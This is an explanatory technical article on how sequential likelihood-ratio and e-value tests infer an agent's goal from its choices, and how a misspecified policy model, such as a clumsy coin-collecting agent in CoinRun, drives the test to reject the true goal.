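# Error guarantees of sequential goal tests when the model of the agent's behavior is wrong

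## Testing goals by watching behavior: likelihood ratios, e-values and their error rates

A sequential goal test is a statistical procedure that uses an agent's choices to infer which of several goals it pursues. The observer states in advance how probable each choice is under each candidate goal, combines the evidence from successive choices, and stops once that evidence passes a threshold. The threshold limits the error rate. For example, if the observer rejects a goal only when the evidence against it reaches 20, the chance of rejecting the agent's real goal is at most 5%, provided that the stated probabilities are right. The method comes from sequential analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with data arriving one item at a time, and it applies to any agent whose choices an observer can record.

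Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) argue in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that if an AI system behaves as if it has a certain goal, knowing that goal helps to predict what it will do in untested situations. They also derive limits on how well behavior alone can support such predictions. Knowing how a system was trained is not enough to identify its goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward comes from reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still ran competently to the end and generally ignored the coin. Seeking the coin and seeking the end of the level had produced the same behavior in training, so only situations in which the two goals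 lead to different choices could distinguish them.

A goal hypothesis is the claim that the agent pursues a stated goal, such as collecting coins. A wrong rejection is the rejection of a goal that the agent pursues. The nominal error rate of a test is the probability of a wrong rejection when the assumed choice probabilities are correct.

### From a goal to choice probabilities

A goal alone does not determine the probabilities of an agent's actions. An agent that wants coins may misjudge a jump and miss one, and an agent that wants the exit may run into coins on the way. The observer therefore needs a policy model, the assumed probabilities of the agent's actions given a goal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, list the three most common policy models in research on inferring preferences from behavior. Under optimality,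 the agent always takes a best action. Under Boltzmann rationality, better actions are more probable, but worse ones still happen. Under causal entropy maximization, the agent trades reward against randomness over its whole course of behavior.

The Boltzmann model, also called the softmax model, is the usual way to allow for mistakes. It sets the probability of action a in state s to

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)),

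where the sum runs over all available actions a′. Q(s, a) is the future reward, measured by the goal in question, that the agent can expect if it takes action a and acts optimally from then on. The number β controls how sharply the agent favors better actions. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the behavior approaches perfect optimality. *Partial Identifiability* is one of many works that rely on the formula: *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) cites a 2007 paper by Ramachandran and Amir for it. With only two actions, the formula reduces to a logistic curve in the difference between their values.

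Researchers fit models of this kind to current systems. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) scores each action of a language model by the value of the state it leads to, turns the scores into probabilities with the Boltzmann formula, and fits the values to the actions the model took. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to seek colored shapes in mazes and then offered them two objects at a time, with 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs. They gave every object a score and predicted choices from the score differences. On pairs not used for fitting, the scores identified the more frequently chosen object 89.73% of the time. This is good evidence that the agents had orderly preferences, but weaker evidence for a policy model, because a sequential test depends on the exact probability of each choice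 and this result only measures whether the model picks the right favorite.

The observer can also model whole trajectories, the full sequences of states and actions, instead of single actions. Langosco and colleagues mention a version in which a trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. They also consider training an agent on the candidate goal and recording what it does, which would capture the habits that training instills, but they judge this computationally intractable. No such model reproduces a real agent exactly, and Skalse and Abate find that very mild misfit can produce very large errors in the inferred reward.

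### Coins, exits and the likelihood ratio

All the numbers below come from a simplified version of CoinRun. Each level contains a coin and an exit, and the observer records whether the agent takes the coin or heads for the exit without it. Goal A is collecting coins, and goal B is reaching the exit. The agent takes the coin with probability 0.9 under the policy model for A and 0.4 under the model for B.

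The 0.4 for an agent with no interest in coins reflects how often coins lie in the path of an agent going somewhere else. Langosco and colleagues therefore computed a baseline, the rate at which an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident. In a later experiment, reported in *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin always at the right-hand end got it in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. So taking many coins is poor evidence of wanting them unless the observer knows how many an indifferent agent would take.

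The likelihood ratio measures the evidence. It is the probability of the observed choices under one policy model divided by their probability under another. Here B goes on top, so that large values count against A:

- Each coin multiplies the ratio by 0.4/0.9 = 4/9.
- Each exit multiplies it by 0.6/0.1 = 6.

The ratio starts at 1, and the observer rejects A when it reaches 20. If the agent chooses exit, coin, exit, exit, the ratio goes to 6, 2.67, 16 and then 96, so the observer rejects A at the fourth level. If the first two choices are both exits, the observer rejects A at the second level, since 6 × 6 = 36. Each exit raises the ratio this much because exits are rare under the model for A. If the observer had used the optimality model for A, with a coin probability of 1, a single exit would have made the ratio infinite.

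Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which makes averages easier to follow. A coin adds ln(4/9) = −0.81, an exit adds ln 6 = 1.79, and the threshold becomes ln 20 = 3.00. In *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026) call the logged ratio the "weight of evidence", a term from the statistician I. J. Good. They credit Good with proving that it is the only measure that adds up across independent observations and respects the likelihood principle, the rule that data bear on hypotheses only through their likelihoods.

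Two measures of the difference between distributions will be needed throughout. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the average log-likelihood advantage per observation of the true distribution P over a model M:

D(P‖M) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/M(x)).

If the agent follows the model for B exactly, the log evidence against A grows on average by 0.4 × (−0.81) + 0.6 × 1.79 = 0.75 per level, which is the KL divergence of the model for B from the model for A. If the agent follows the model for A exactly, the log evidence against A falls on average by 0.55 per level, which is the KL divergence of the model for A from the model for B. The two numbers differ because KL divergence is not symmetric.

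Total variation distance, a simpler measure, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. With two outcomes, it equals the difference between the coin probabilities, so it is 0.5 for models A and B. Unlike KL divergence, it never exceeds 1, and it stays small when one model gives probability zero to something that rarely happens.

### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

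*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) presented the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), the classic procedure for deciding between two fully specified hypotheses. The observer rejects A when the likelihood ratio reaches an upper threshold, accepts A when it falls to a lower one, and keeps watching in between. Let α be the tolerated chance of rejecting A when its model is true, and γ the tolerated chance of accepting A when the model for B is true. An upper threshold of 1/α and a lower threshold of γ keep both error rates within their limits. If α and γ are both 5%, the thresholds are 20 and 0.05. In the coin example, four coins in a row bring the ratio to 0.039, so the observer accepts A.

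Textbooks often recommend slightly closer thresholds, (1 − γ)/α and γ/(1 − α), which are 19 and 0.053 here. These are only approximate because they are derived as if the ratio landed exactly on the threshold. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) describes 1/α and γ as the conservative choice.

The SPRT is attractive because it is fast. Ramdas and Wang simulate a test of a fair coin against one that lands heads 60% of the time, with both error rates set at 5%. The best test with a fixed sample size needs 280 tosses. The SPRT stops after 137.7 tosses on average when the coin is fair and after 139.3 when it is biased. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that among all tests with the same power, the SPRT needs the fewest observations on average, but their theorem covers only the two hypotheses written into the test. The simulation also includes a coin that fits neither hypothesis,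 landing heads 55% of the time. For that coin, the SPRT took 234.5 tosses on average and chose each hypothesis about half the time.

### E-values, and why the likelihood ratio has mean one

The guarantee behind the threshold 1/α can be stated more generally using e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most one under the null, the hypothesis that a test may reject. In a goal test, the null consists of a goal together with its policy model. The "e" stands for both evidence and expectation. Grünwald, Koolen and Ziegel write in *E-values* that the term dates only from 2019, although the underlying objects are much older.

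The test can be understood as a bet against the null. Someone who doubts the null pays one dollar for a ticket whose payoff depends on the agent's next choice. In the coin example, the ticket pays 44 cents if the agent takes the coin and six dollars if it takes the exit. If the null is true, the ticket returns at most a dollar on average. A bettor who reinvests everything at each round and turns one dollar into twenty therefore has good reason to think that the quoted odds are wrong.

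The likelihood ratio is the standard example of an e-value, and the proof takes one line. Write p_A(x) and p_B(x) for the probabilities of choice x under the two policy models. If the null is true, choice x occurs with probability p_A(x), and the mean of the ratio is

Σ p_A(x) × p_B(x)/p_A(x) = Σ p_B(x) = 1.

In numbers, 0.9 × 4/9 + 0.1 × 6 = 0.4 + 0.6 = 1. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) gives the same argument for continuous data.

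The p_A terms cancel only if the null's policy model is exactly right. The p_A that weights the sum is the probability that the agent actually makes each choice, and the p_A in the denominator is the probability that the observer wrote down beforehand. Under the null these are equal, so they cancel. If the agent's real probabilities are r(x) instead, the mean becomes Σ r(x) × p_B(x)/p_A(x), which need not equal one.

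The model for B does not have to meet this requirement. The probabilities in the numerator sum to one whatever model they come from, so a poor model of the rival goal slows the test but leaves its error guarantee intact. Ramdas and Wang illustrate this with normally distributed data whose true mean is 0.3, tested against a null of zero. A ratio built for a mean of 0.1 is still a valid e-value, but it grows more slowly than the ratio built for 0.3.

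The numerator of the likelihood ratio does not have to be a plausible alternative to the null. Chugg and colleagues discuss a test of randomness that compresses a string of supposed coin flips with the program zip. The number of bits saved is the logarithm of an e-value, so a large saving is evidence that the flips were not random. Still, nobody would conclude that zip's implicit distribution generated them. A large e-value is evidence against the null, but supporting any particular alternative takes further argument.

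In a goal test, the observer collects evidence over many choices, so the evidence has to remain valid as it accumulates. An e-process is a running measure of evidence that is an e-value at every stopping time, where a stopping time is any rule for stopping that uses only the data so far. Chugg and colleagues point out that a sequence of e-values, each valid at its own fixed time, may not be an e-process, since an observer could stop when one happens to be large. A running product is an e-process if, under the null, each factor has mean at most one given everything that came before it. The likelihood ratio meets this condition even when the agent's choices are dependent, as long as the policy model gives the right probability for each choice given the earlier ones.

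Auditors of AI systems have begun to use these tools. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) build e-processes, starting from the SPRT's likelihood ratio, to test whether an AI system performs acceptably on every sizable group of inputs. The auditor may choose each new case based on earlier results and stop at any time, and some of their audits reached a conclusion after only 20 observations. Their null hypothesis concerns rates of correct answers, which an auditor can specify with a single number, whereas a goal test needs a probability for every action the agent might take.

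### Ville's inequality and tests that stop only to reject

The mean-one property yields the error rate through a result of the French mathematician Jean Ville from 1939, several years before Wald's test. Suppose that the null is true and that the observer stops when the likelihood ratio reaches 1/α or after n choices, whichever comes first. Since each factor has mean one given the past, no stopping rule of this kind can change the average, and the ratio at the moment of stopping also has mean one. In the runs where the ratio reached the threshold, it stands at 1/α or higher. In all other runs it is at least zero. Therefore

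1 ≥ (1/α) × P(the ratio reaches 1/α within n choices),

and the probability on the right is at most α. The bound does not depend on n, so it also covers the event that the ratio ever reaches 1/α, however long the observer goes on watching. This is Ville's inequality. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, note that Ville himself called it the theorem of gamblers' ruin: a gambler who starts with one unit and plays at fair odds has little chance of ever winning the casino's entire capital.

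Ordinary significance tests lack this protection. In most typical settings, an experimenter who recomputes a p-value after every observation and stops at the first one below 0.05 is certain to reject a true null eventually. Even a limited number of looks raises the false-positive rate. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (Sokolova and Sokolov, 2026) simulated a trial with 20 interim looks and found false-positive rates of 13–15% for uncorrected methods. The protection can reduce power, however. In the same simulation, the e-process detected a real effect 72.3% of the time, against 86.1% for a conventional design calibrated to that schedule of looks, but the e-process did better when the experimenters monitored continuously.

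Ville's bound can also be loose. If an agent takes the coin with probability 0.9, exactly the probability in the model for A, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is about 2.3%, less than half the nominal 5%. The gap arises because the ratio often overshoots 20. Each increase multiplies it by 6, so it can land at 36, for example, while the bound treats every crossing as if it landed exactly on 20. Ramdas and colleagues regard overshoot as a minor effect in most applications, but it matters in a test with so few, large steps.

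Because the bound holds however long the test runs, the observer can drop Wald's lower threshold and stop only to reject. Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins developed such one-sided procedures, called power-one tests, in the 1960s. The test runs forever with probability at least 1 − α if the null is true, and eventually rejects with probability one if the null is false and the log evidence rises on average. The observer never formally accepts A, and does not reject it while the evidence stays below the threshold. From here on, the coin example uses this version with a rejection threshold of 20.

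How quickly a one-sided test rejects depends on its growth rate, the average log evidence gained per observation when the null is false. Saha and Ramdas (2024), in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*, recall the classical result that, for two fully specified hypotheses, the likelihood ratio achieves the highest possible growth rate, which equals the KL divergence of the alternative from the null. For an agent that matches the model for B, this rate is the 0.75 computed above. Dividing the threshold ln 20 by 0.75 predicts a rejection after about four levels, but the exact average is a little over five, again because of overshoot.

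### Three agents that all want coins

The last part of the setup is the agent. We consider three agents that all pursue goal A and differ only in how reliably they achieve it.

| Agent | Actual probability of taking the coin | Total variation distance from model A | KL divergence from model A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the model | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Mildly clumsy | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Very clumsy | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.31 |

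The Boltzmann formula can produce all three coin probabilities from the same goal. If the coin and the exit keep the values that goal A gives them, lowering β to 63% of its original size reduces the coin probability from 0.9 to 0.8. Lowering β to 18% of its original size reduces the probability to 0.6. Each agent still prefers the coin and takes it more often than not.

Goal hypothesis A is true of all three agents, so rejecting it would be wrong in every case. The null includes the figure 0.9 as well as the goal. It is true of the first agent, so Ville's inequality caps the risk of wrongly rejecting it for that agent at 5%. For the two clumsy agents, the test's policy models are all misspecified, because none matches the agents' actual choice probabilities. The null is therefore false for these agents even though the goal is right, and the 5% cap does not apply.

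## Why models of an agent's behavior do not fit exactly

A goal test always tests a goal together with a policy model, which describes how an agent with that goal chooses. If the likelihood ratio reaches 20, the observer has evidence that the goal or the policy model is wrong, but cannot tell from the ratio which. For example, an agent that heads for the exit three times in a row may not care about coins, or it may want them but be bad at jumping.

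An agent that keeps failing to reach a goal may lack the ability rather than the goal, as Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out for tests of language models in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. An exact model of how an agent's goals lead to its behavior would remove this ambiguity. Skalse and Abate (2023) think that nobody will ever have one for human behavior, except perhaps in narrow domains. Their paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cites work by Orsini and colleagues that found observable differences between human data and data generated from the standard policy models.

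### How the link fails

Some agents have habits that their goal does not explain. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) describes a person who leaves home for either a grocery store to the northeast or a workplace to the southeast. Two routes to the store take the same time, one starting east and one starting north, and the person prefers the northern one because it passes through a park. If the person starts east, an observer who assumes only that the person walks efficiently learns nothing, since east is an efficient start for both destinations. An observer who knows that the person prefers the park route infers that the person is going to work.

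Language models have such habits too. Arghal and colleagues instructed GPT-OSS-20B, a small language model from OpenAI, to walk to a goal square in a grid, one move at a time. In some grids, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one contained a key that opened nothing. A policy model based on path length gives each path a probability of 50%, but the agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. In another set of grids with a useless key, 97.2% of the moves were optimal, but three quarters of the rest went toward the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. An observer whose candidate goals include collecting keys would count these choices as evidence against the assigned goal.

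Other errors come from not planning far enough ahead. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) models an agent that makes a partial plan, carries it out and then plans again. Each time it plans, it draws a search budget at random and runs a noisy search within that budget, favoring promising states. With a small probability it takes a random action instead of the planned one. The model can also include temporary confusion about the goal, as when the agent stacks lettered blocks to spell "paer" instead of "pear".

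In one puzzle, the agent wants a red gem behind two locked doors, and each key works only once. The agent uses a key on the first door instead of fetching the other two keys, and gets stuck. Human observers recognized red as the goal as soon as the agent opened the first door. At that point the Boltzmann model lowered the probability of red and raised that of a yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach without a key. A Boltzmann agent works out the value of every state in advance, so it would hardly ever put its own goal out of reach. The planning-limited model still favored red, and across 16 such scenes its inferences correlated with human judgments at 0.87. It did slightly worse than simpler models on scenes where the agent took only a few false steps.

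An agent's myopia misleads an observer even when the agent makes no irreversible mistake. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulates an agent that counts only the rewards within a few steps. The agent walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond its horizon. An observer who uses the Boltzmann model concludes that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the distant one.

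An agent can also act sensibly on wrong beliefs about its environment. Chan and colleagues model the illusion of control by raising the probability of each outcome to a power n and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. With n = 3, an agent whose jumps succeed 80% of the time acts as if they succeeded 98% of the time, so it attempts jumps that a better-informed agent would avoid.

Arghal and colleagues looked for wrong beliefs inside their language model by training a classifier to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activations. They then computed the best moves on the reconstructed grid. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. This suggests that many of the errors came from an inaccurate internal map rather than a different goal. But chance explains part of the agreement, since one or two of the four possible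 moves are optimal in most positions, and the reconstruction identified only about 70% of the cells correctly.

Behavior also varies with context. The same agent made optimal moves 97.3% of the time on 7-by-7 grids but only 78.7% of the time on 15-by-15 grids. It made no mistakes on open grids, but a third of its moves were wrong on the most maze-like ones. A policy model with one fixed error rate cannot fit all of these conditions. In the coin example, suppose an agent takes 98% of the coins on level ground and 58% of the coins behind a pit, and a fifth of the levels have a pit. Its average rate is 0.9, exactly as in the model for A, but an observer who watches it mainly on pit levels will see it take coins much less often than the model predicts.

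### Why systematic error differs from softmax noise

The Boltzmann model allows for mistakes, but only the kind assumed in its derivation. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the version of this derivation that economists use. At every choice, each action a gets a random bonus ε(a), which the agent knows and the observer does not. The agent takes the action with the largest Q(s, a) + ε(a). If the bonuses are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the observer sees each action with exactly its softmax probability, and β is the inverse of the distribution's scale.

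Two actions of equal value are therefore equally likely, serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones, and a mistake at one choice does not make the same mistake more likely at the next. Systematic errors break these rules. The walker favors one of two equally good routes, and the gem seeker readily makes the most serious mistake. No value of β reproduces either pattern.

Repetition is another sign of systematic error. *Introducing Project Telos* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues) shows a grid in which the language model's chosen moves on two neighboring squares point at each other, so an agent that followed them would go back and forth forever. Each round trip contains one move away from the goal. If a softmax gave such moves a probability of 10%, ten round trips would have a probability of at most one in ten billion.

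The clumsy coin collectors are a milder case, since correcting β alone would fix the model. The walker and the gem seeker need a different model. Watching for longer does not solve the problem in any of these cases, because an error in the assumed probabilities recurs and accumulates, while random errors of the expected size average out over many choices.

### What inverse reinforcement learning tolerates

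Most of the theory about ill-fitting policy models comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behavior instead of choosing among listed goals. This also requires assuming a link between reward and behavior. In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate ask whether an algorithm that assumes a different link from the one the agent follows still infers an equivalent reward from unlimited data. Their lenient standard of equivalence requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true one, while their strict standard requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

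| Policy model | Misfit tolerated under the lenient standard | Misfit tolerated under the strict standard |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None, and the ranking is out of reach even without misfit |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Only a wrong β |
| Causal entropy maximization | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

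None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount rate, which sets how quickly future rewards lose value, or to a wrong account of how actions change the environment. Myopia is an error of the first kind, and false beliefs are an error of the second. The Boltzmann model is the most robust of the three, and it still works for all the clumsy coin collectors because they take the coin more often than not.

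That tolerance does not carry over to a goal test with fixed probabilities. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows why it holds in reward inference. An agent with reward θ and sharpness β′ behaves exactly like an agent with sharpness β and reward (β′/β)θ, so a learner that assumes the wrong β infers the reward correctly except for its scale. For the mildly clumsy agent, it would infer that coins matter 63% as much as they really do, but it would still identify the goal as collecting coins. In a goal test, the model for A fixes the coin probability at 0.9, which leaves no reward scale to absorb the misfit, so the misfit changes the likelihood ratio.

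The same work considers agents that are slightly mistaken about their objective. It finds that the inferred reward transfers to new environments about as well as the agent itself does. This is more encouraging than the earlier theorems, but it assumes that a single reward close to the true reward explains the agent's behavior in every environment. That assumption could fail in the useless key example, because a language model may be drawn to keys only in game-like grids.

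Small errors in the assumed behavior can also have large effects. In their 2024 paper on sensitivity to misspecification, Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies alike. They prove that for any continuous policy model, including the Boltzmann model, two policies can be arbitrarily close while the distance between the rewards behind them is close to 1. For example, with β = 1, an agent that values the coin 0.04 more than the exit takes the coin 51% of the time, and one that values it 0.04 less takes it 49% of the time, so agents with opposite preferences have policies that differ by only two percentage points. An arbitrarily small error in the discount rate can also lead to a distance of about 0.5, which they interpret as the two rewards having almost nothing in common.

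These results describe the worst case over all conceivable rewards. A list of two goals with coin probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 contains no such nearly identical pair. Skalse and Abate say that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward is still included.

Chan and colleagues measured how much a wrong model harms inference in more typical cases. They simulated agents with eight kinds of irrationality in 20 small random environments, where the true reward was one of 64 possibilities. They ran exact Bayesian inference twice, once with the correct model of each agent's irrationality and once with a default Boltzmann model. The default gave far worse results, sometimes worse than ignoring the behavior and keeping the prior. An observer who knew the type of irrationality but not its degree still often did much better than one who used the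 default, and confusing two kinds of myopia did little harm.

An agent's irrationality can help an observer infer its reward, if the observer models the irrationality correctly. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whatever their reward, so the observer learned almost nothing. Drivers who planned three steps ahead overtook only if they cared enough about speed, so their behavior revealed part of their reward. All of these drivers were simulated, so a correct model existed by construction, whereas an observer of a real agent would first have to find one.

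### Learning the link from known goals

One way to find a better link between goals and behavior is to watch agents whose goals are already known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) recommends collecting behavior on tasks with known rewards, then either fitting a policy model to it or learning to map behavior directly to rewards. However, Skalse and Abate report in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that Shah and colleagues ran into significant practical difficulties in 2019 when they tried to learn the policy model and the reward in separate steps.

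GRAIL applies the idea to a finite list of goals, which makes it the closest of these methods to a goal test. For each candidate goal, Elhadad and colleagues train a policy to imitate demonstrations by an agent pursuing that goal, so any habit in the demonstrations becomes part of the policy. They then compare the first part of a new agent's path with what each policy would do and choose the goal whose policy matches best.

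A grid version of the park example had two goals and an agent that preferred one of several equally short routes. After 20–40% of the path, all three versions of GRAIL identified the goal perfectly, with a score of 1.0 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. The comparison method, which learns by trial and error how valuable each action is for each goal, scored 0.3–0.5.

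The advantage was smaller for agents that made pointless turns. With six candidate goals and 30% of the path visible, GRAIL scored between 0.77 and 0.84, against 0.57 for the comparison method. When the agents took the shortest path and there were only two goals, the comparison method did slightly better, scoring 1.0 against GRAIL's 0.93–0.96. A learned link therefore helps mainly where the usual assumptions fail.

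GRAIL supplies only part of what a test with an error guarantee needs. Its score is an average squared difference between actions, not a probability, so it does not yield an e-value. Elhadad and colleagues leave calibrated probabilities to future work. A learned policy is also only an estimate. They used seven demonstrations per goal in the grid, and an agent that takes the coin 70% of the time would take it in all seven levels about 8% of the time. The demonstrations must also come from an agent with the same habits as the one being tested. In the experiments, one procedure generated both the demonstrations and the test behavior, but an observer who does not know an AI system's goal cannot get demonstrations labeled by goal from that system.

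### Wrong reward or poor fit

Whether misfit is visible depends on how many goals the observer considers. Skalse and Abate note in their 2023 paper that if a policy gives every action a positive probability, some reward reproduces it exactly under the Boltzmann model. The construction is short. Call the agent's actual policy π and set

Q(s, a) = ln π(a | s) / β.

The softmax of these values is π. A matching reward is Q(s, a) minus the discounted value that the agent can expect from its best next action.

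An observer who allows every possible reward will therefore never see a poor fit, however strange the behavior. The misfit shows up as a wrong reward instead. The observer interprets the language model's detours as a desire for keys, and the walker's habit as a reward for going north. Such an interpretation is sometimes right, since the walker may enjoy the park, but the observer cannot tell from the quality of the fit.

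When the list of goals is short, an observer may be able to see that none of the models fits. The very clumsy agent takes about 60 coins in 100 levels, but the model for A predicts 90, give or take 3, and the model for B predicts 40, give or take 5. An observer who checks for poor fit can notice that both predictions are far off before trusting either answer. A plain likelihood ratio does not include this check because it only compares the two models with each other.

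### Whether behavior can determine a goal

A more basic objection to goal tests is that behavior may not determine a goal, even with unlimited data. Many reward functions explain the same choices, which Rawat and Rust list among the problems shared by economics and machine learning. The problem gets worse if the link between goal and behavior is also unknown. An agent that wants coins and pursues them perfectly makes the same choices as one that hates coins and always does the opposite of what it wants. Skalse and Abate's long 2024 paper describes impossibility theorems by Armstrong and Mindermann for learning the reward and the link together from one stream of behavior. A general preference for simple explanations does not rule out the degenerate ones.

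Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any measurement reflects only how well a formal model fits a system. Part of their argument is that an observer can always describe a goal in more detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want this piece, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. And in a maze without cheese, wandering at random serves the goal of finding cheese as well as any other behavior.

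A goal test is compatible with much of this because it only compares how well a few stated hypotheses predict the agent's choices, rather than looking for the one true description of what the agent wants. The hypotheses on a finite list may be distinguishable by their predictions even when those on an unlimited list are not. If the list includes both the hungry mouse and the cheese-loving mouse, the observer can offer bread to tell them apart. If no available situation separates two hypotheses, the observer should treat them as one. Rajcic and Søgaard do not object to using such measures as practical tools, as long as users state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings.

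Arghal and colleagues cite a 2016 result by Amin and Singh that supports the reply in principle. An observer who can design the environments can identify an agent's goal if the agent sees everything and acts optimally in every environment. Arghal and colleagues doubt that language models meet these conditions. When the conditions fail, differences in predictions can distinguish one pair of goal and link from another, but not goals alone. For example, an agent that wants coins but gets only 40% of them matches the model for B exactly, so watching more of the same levels will never show which goal it has. The observer has to change the levels, for instance by putting the coin where reaching it takes no skill.

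## How a likelihood-ratio test settles on the wrong goal

When an agent's actual choice probabilities match neither policy model, the likelihood ratio still moves, on average, toward the model closer to the agent's behavior. If that model belongs to the wrong goal, further observation strengthens the wrong conclusion. In the coin test, the very clumsy agent wants coins but gets only 60% of them, and an observer who watches long enough is certain to reject the right goal. For the mildly clumsy agent, which gets 80%, the risk of rejecting the right goal is about 19% instead of the nominal 5%. The calculations below treat the agent's choices as independent, with the same coin probability at every level.

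### The direction of the drift

Let Q(x) be the probability with which the agent really makes choice x. The drift is the average change in the log-likelihood ratio per choice when the choices come from Q:

drift = Σ Q(x) ln(p_B(x)/p_A(x)).

Dividing both probabilities inside the logarithm by Q(x) leaves the ratio unchanged, and the logarithm then splits into ln(Q(x)/p_A(x)) − ln(Q(x)/p_B(x)). The average of each part is a KL divergence, so

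drift = D(Q‖A) − D(Q‖B),

where A and B stand for the policy models of the two goals. The evidence against A grows on average if the model for B fits the behavior better, and shrinks if the model for A does. The goal that the agent actually pursues does not appear in the formula.

For the very clumsy agent, the divergence is 0.31 from the model for A and 0.08 from the model for B, so the log evidence against A grows by 0.23 per level. For the mildly clumsy agent, the divergences are 0.04 and 0.33, so the evidence shrinks by 0.29 per level. The test can also make the opposite mistake. An agent that only wants the exit might take 75% of the coins if most of them lie on its way. The log evidence against A then shrinks by 0.16 per level, which favors the hypothesis that the agent collects coins.

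If the agent takes the coin with probability q, the drift is 1.79 − 2.60q, which changes sign at q = 0.688. An agent that takes two thirds of the coins clearly prefers them, but its behavior still moves the test toward the exit goal on average. In the Boltzmann formula, the sign changes when the agent's sharpness β falls below 36% of the value the observer assumed.

The changeover lies above 0.65, the midpoint between the two models. An agent with a coin probability of 0.67 is nearer to the model for A in total variation distance (0.23 against 0.27) but nearer to the model for B in KL divergence, because each exit counts heavily against the model for A. Huber's robust test limits this weight by clipping the likelihood ratio for each observation.

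The choice of rival goal matters as much as the model of the true goal. Suppose coins lay so close to the route that an exit seeker took 70% of them. With that model for B, the drift changes sign at a coin-taking rate of 0.814. Even the mildly clumsy agent falls below that rate, so the evidence drifts toward the wrong goal. The drift is only 0.019 per level, but the test would still reject the true goal after around 160 levels. Whether a policy model is good enough for a goal therefore depends on which alternatives the test compares it with.

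### Why stricter thresholds do not help

*Random Walks, Large Deviations, and Martingales*, a chapter of course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, treats the log-likelihood ratio as a random walk, a sum of independent steps. The chapter derives Wald's equality, which states that the average position of the walk when it stops equals the drift times the average number of steps. Without overshoot, the walk for the very clumsy agent would stop at ln 20 = 3.00, and the observer would reject A after 3.00/0.23 = 13 levels on average. Overshoot raises the exact average to between 16 and 17. Half of all rejections come by the ninth level, but a few long runs pull up the average.

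If the observer keeps recording for 100 levels and sees 60 coins and 40 exits, the likelihood ratio against A is about 10^10. The ratio varies widely between runs, because replacing one coin with an exit multiplies it by 13.5. With 65 coins, the ratio would be about 22,000, still far above any usual threshold.

Both models predicted the choices poorly, and the likelihood ratio only compares them with each other, so even a value this large is not overwhelming proof. A model with the correct coin probability of 0.6 would have given the same 100 choices about 3,300 times the probability that the model for B gave them.

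An observer can guard against random error by requiring stronger evidence than a 5% test does, but this makes a reversed drift more harmful. In *Mismatched Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2021), Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas study the SPRT when the distributions used in the test differ from the real ones. They prove that if the mismatch reverses the sign of the drift under a hypothesis, the probability of rejecting that hypothesis when it is true tends to one as both thresholds move outward.

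The table applies this to the very clumsy agent. Here the observer uses Wald's two-sided test, which can also accept A.

| Nominal error rate on each side | Thresholds for the ratio | Chance of rejecting A |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 and 0.05 | about 71% |
| 1% | 100 and 0.01 | 78–85% |
| One in a million | 1,000,000 and 0.000001 | 98.5–99% |

The test accepts A only if the evidence moves against the drift and reaches the lower threshold. Luck can be enough when that threshold is close. At the 5% thresholds, four coins in a row are enough, and the very clumsy agent starts with such a run 13% of the time. A distant threshold requires much more luck, while each level adds to the drift toward the upper one. The one-sided test has no lower threshold, so a lucky start only delays the rejection.

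### Bayesian posteriors behave the same way

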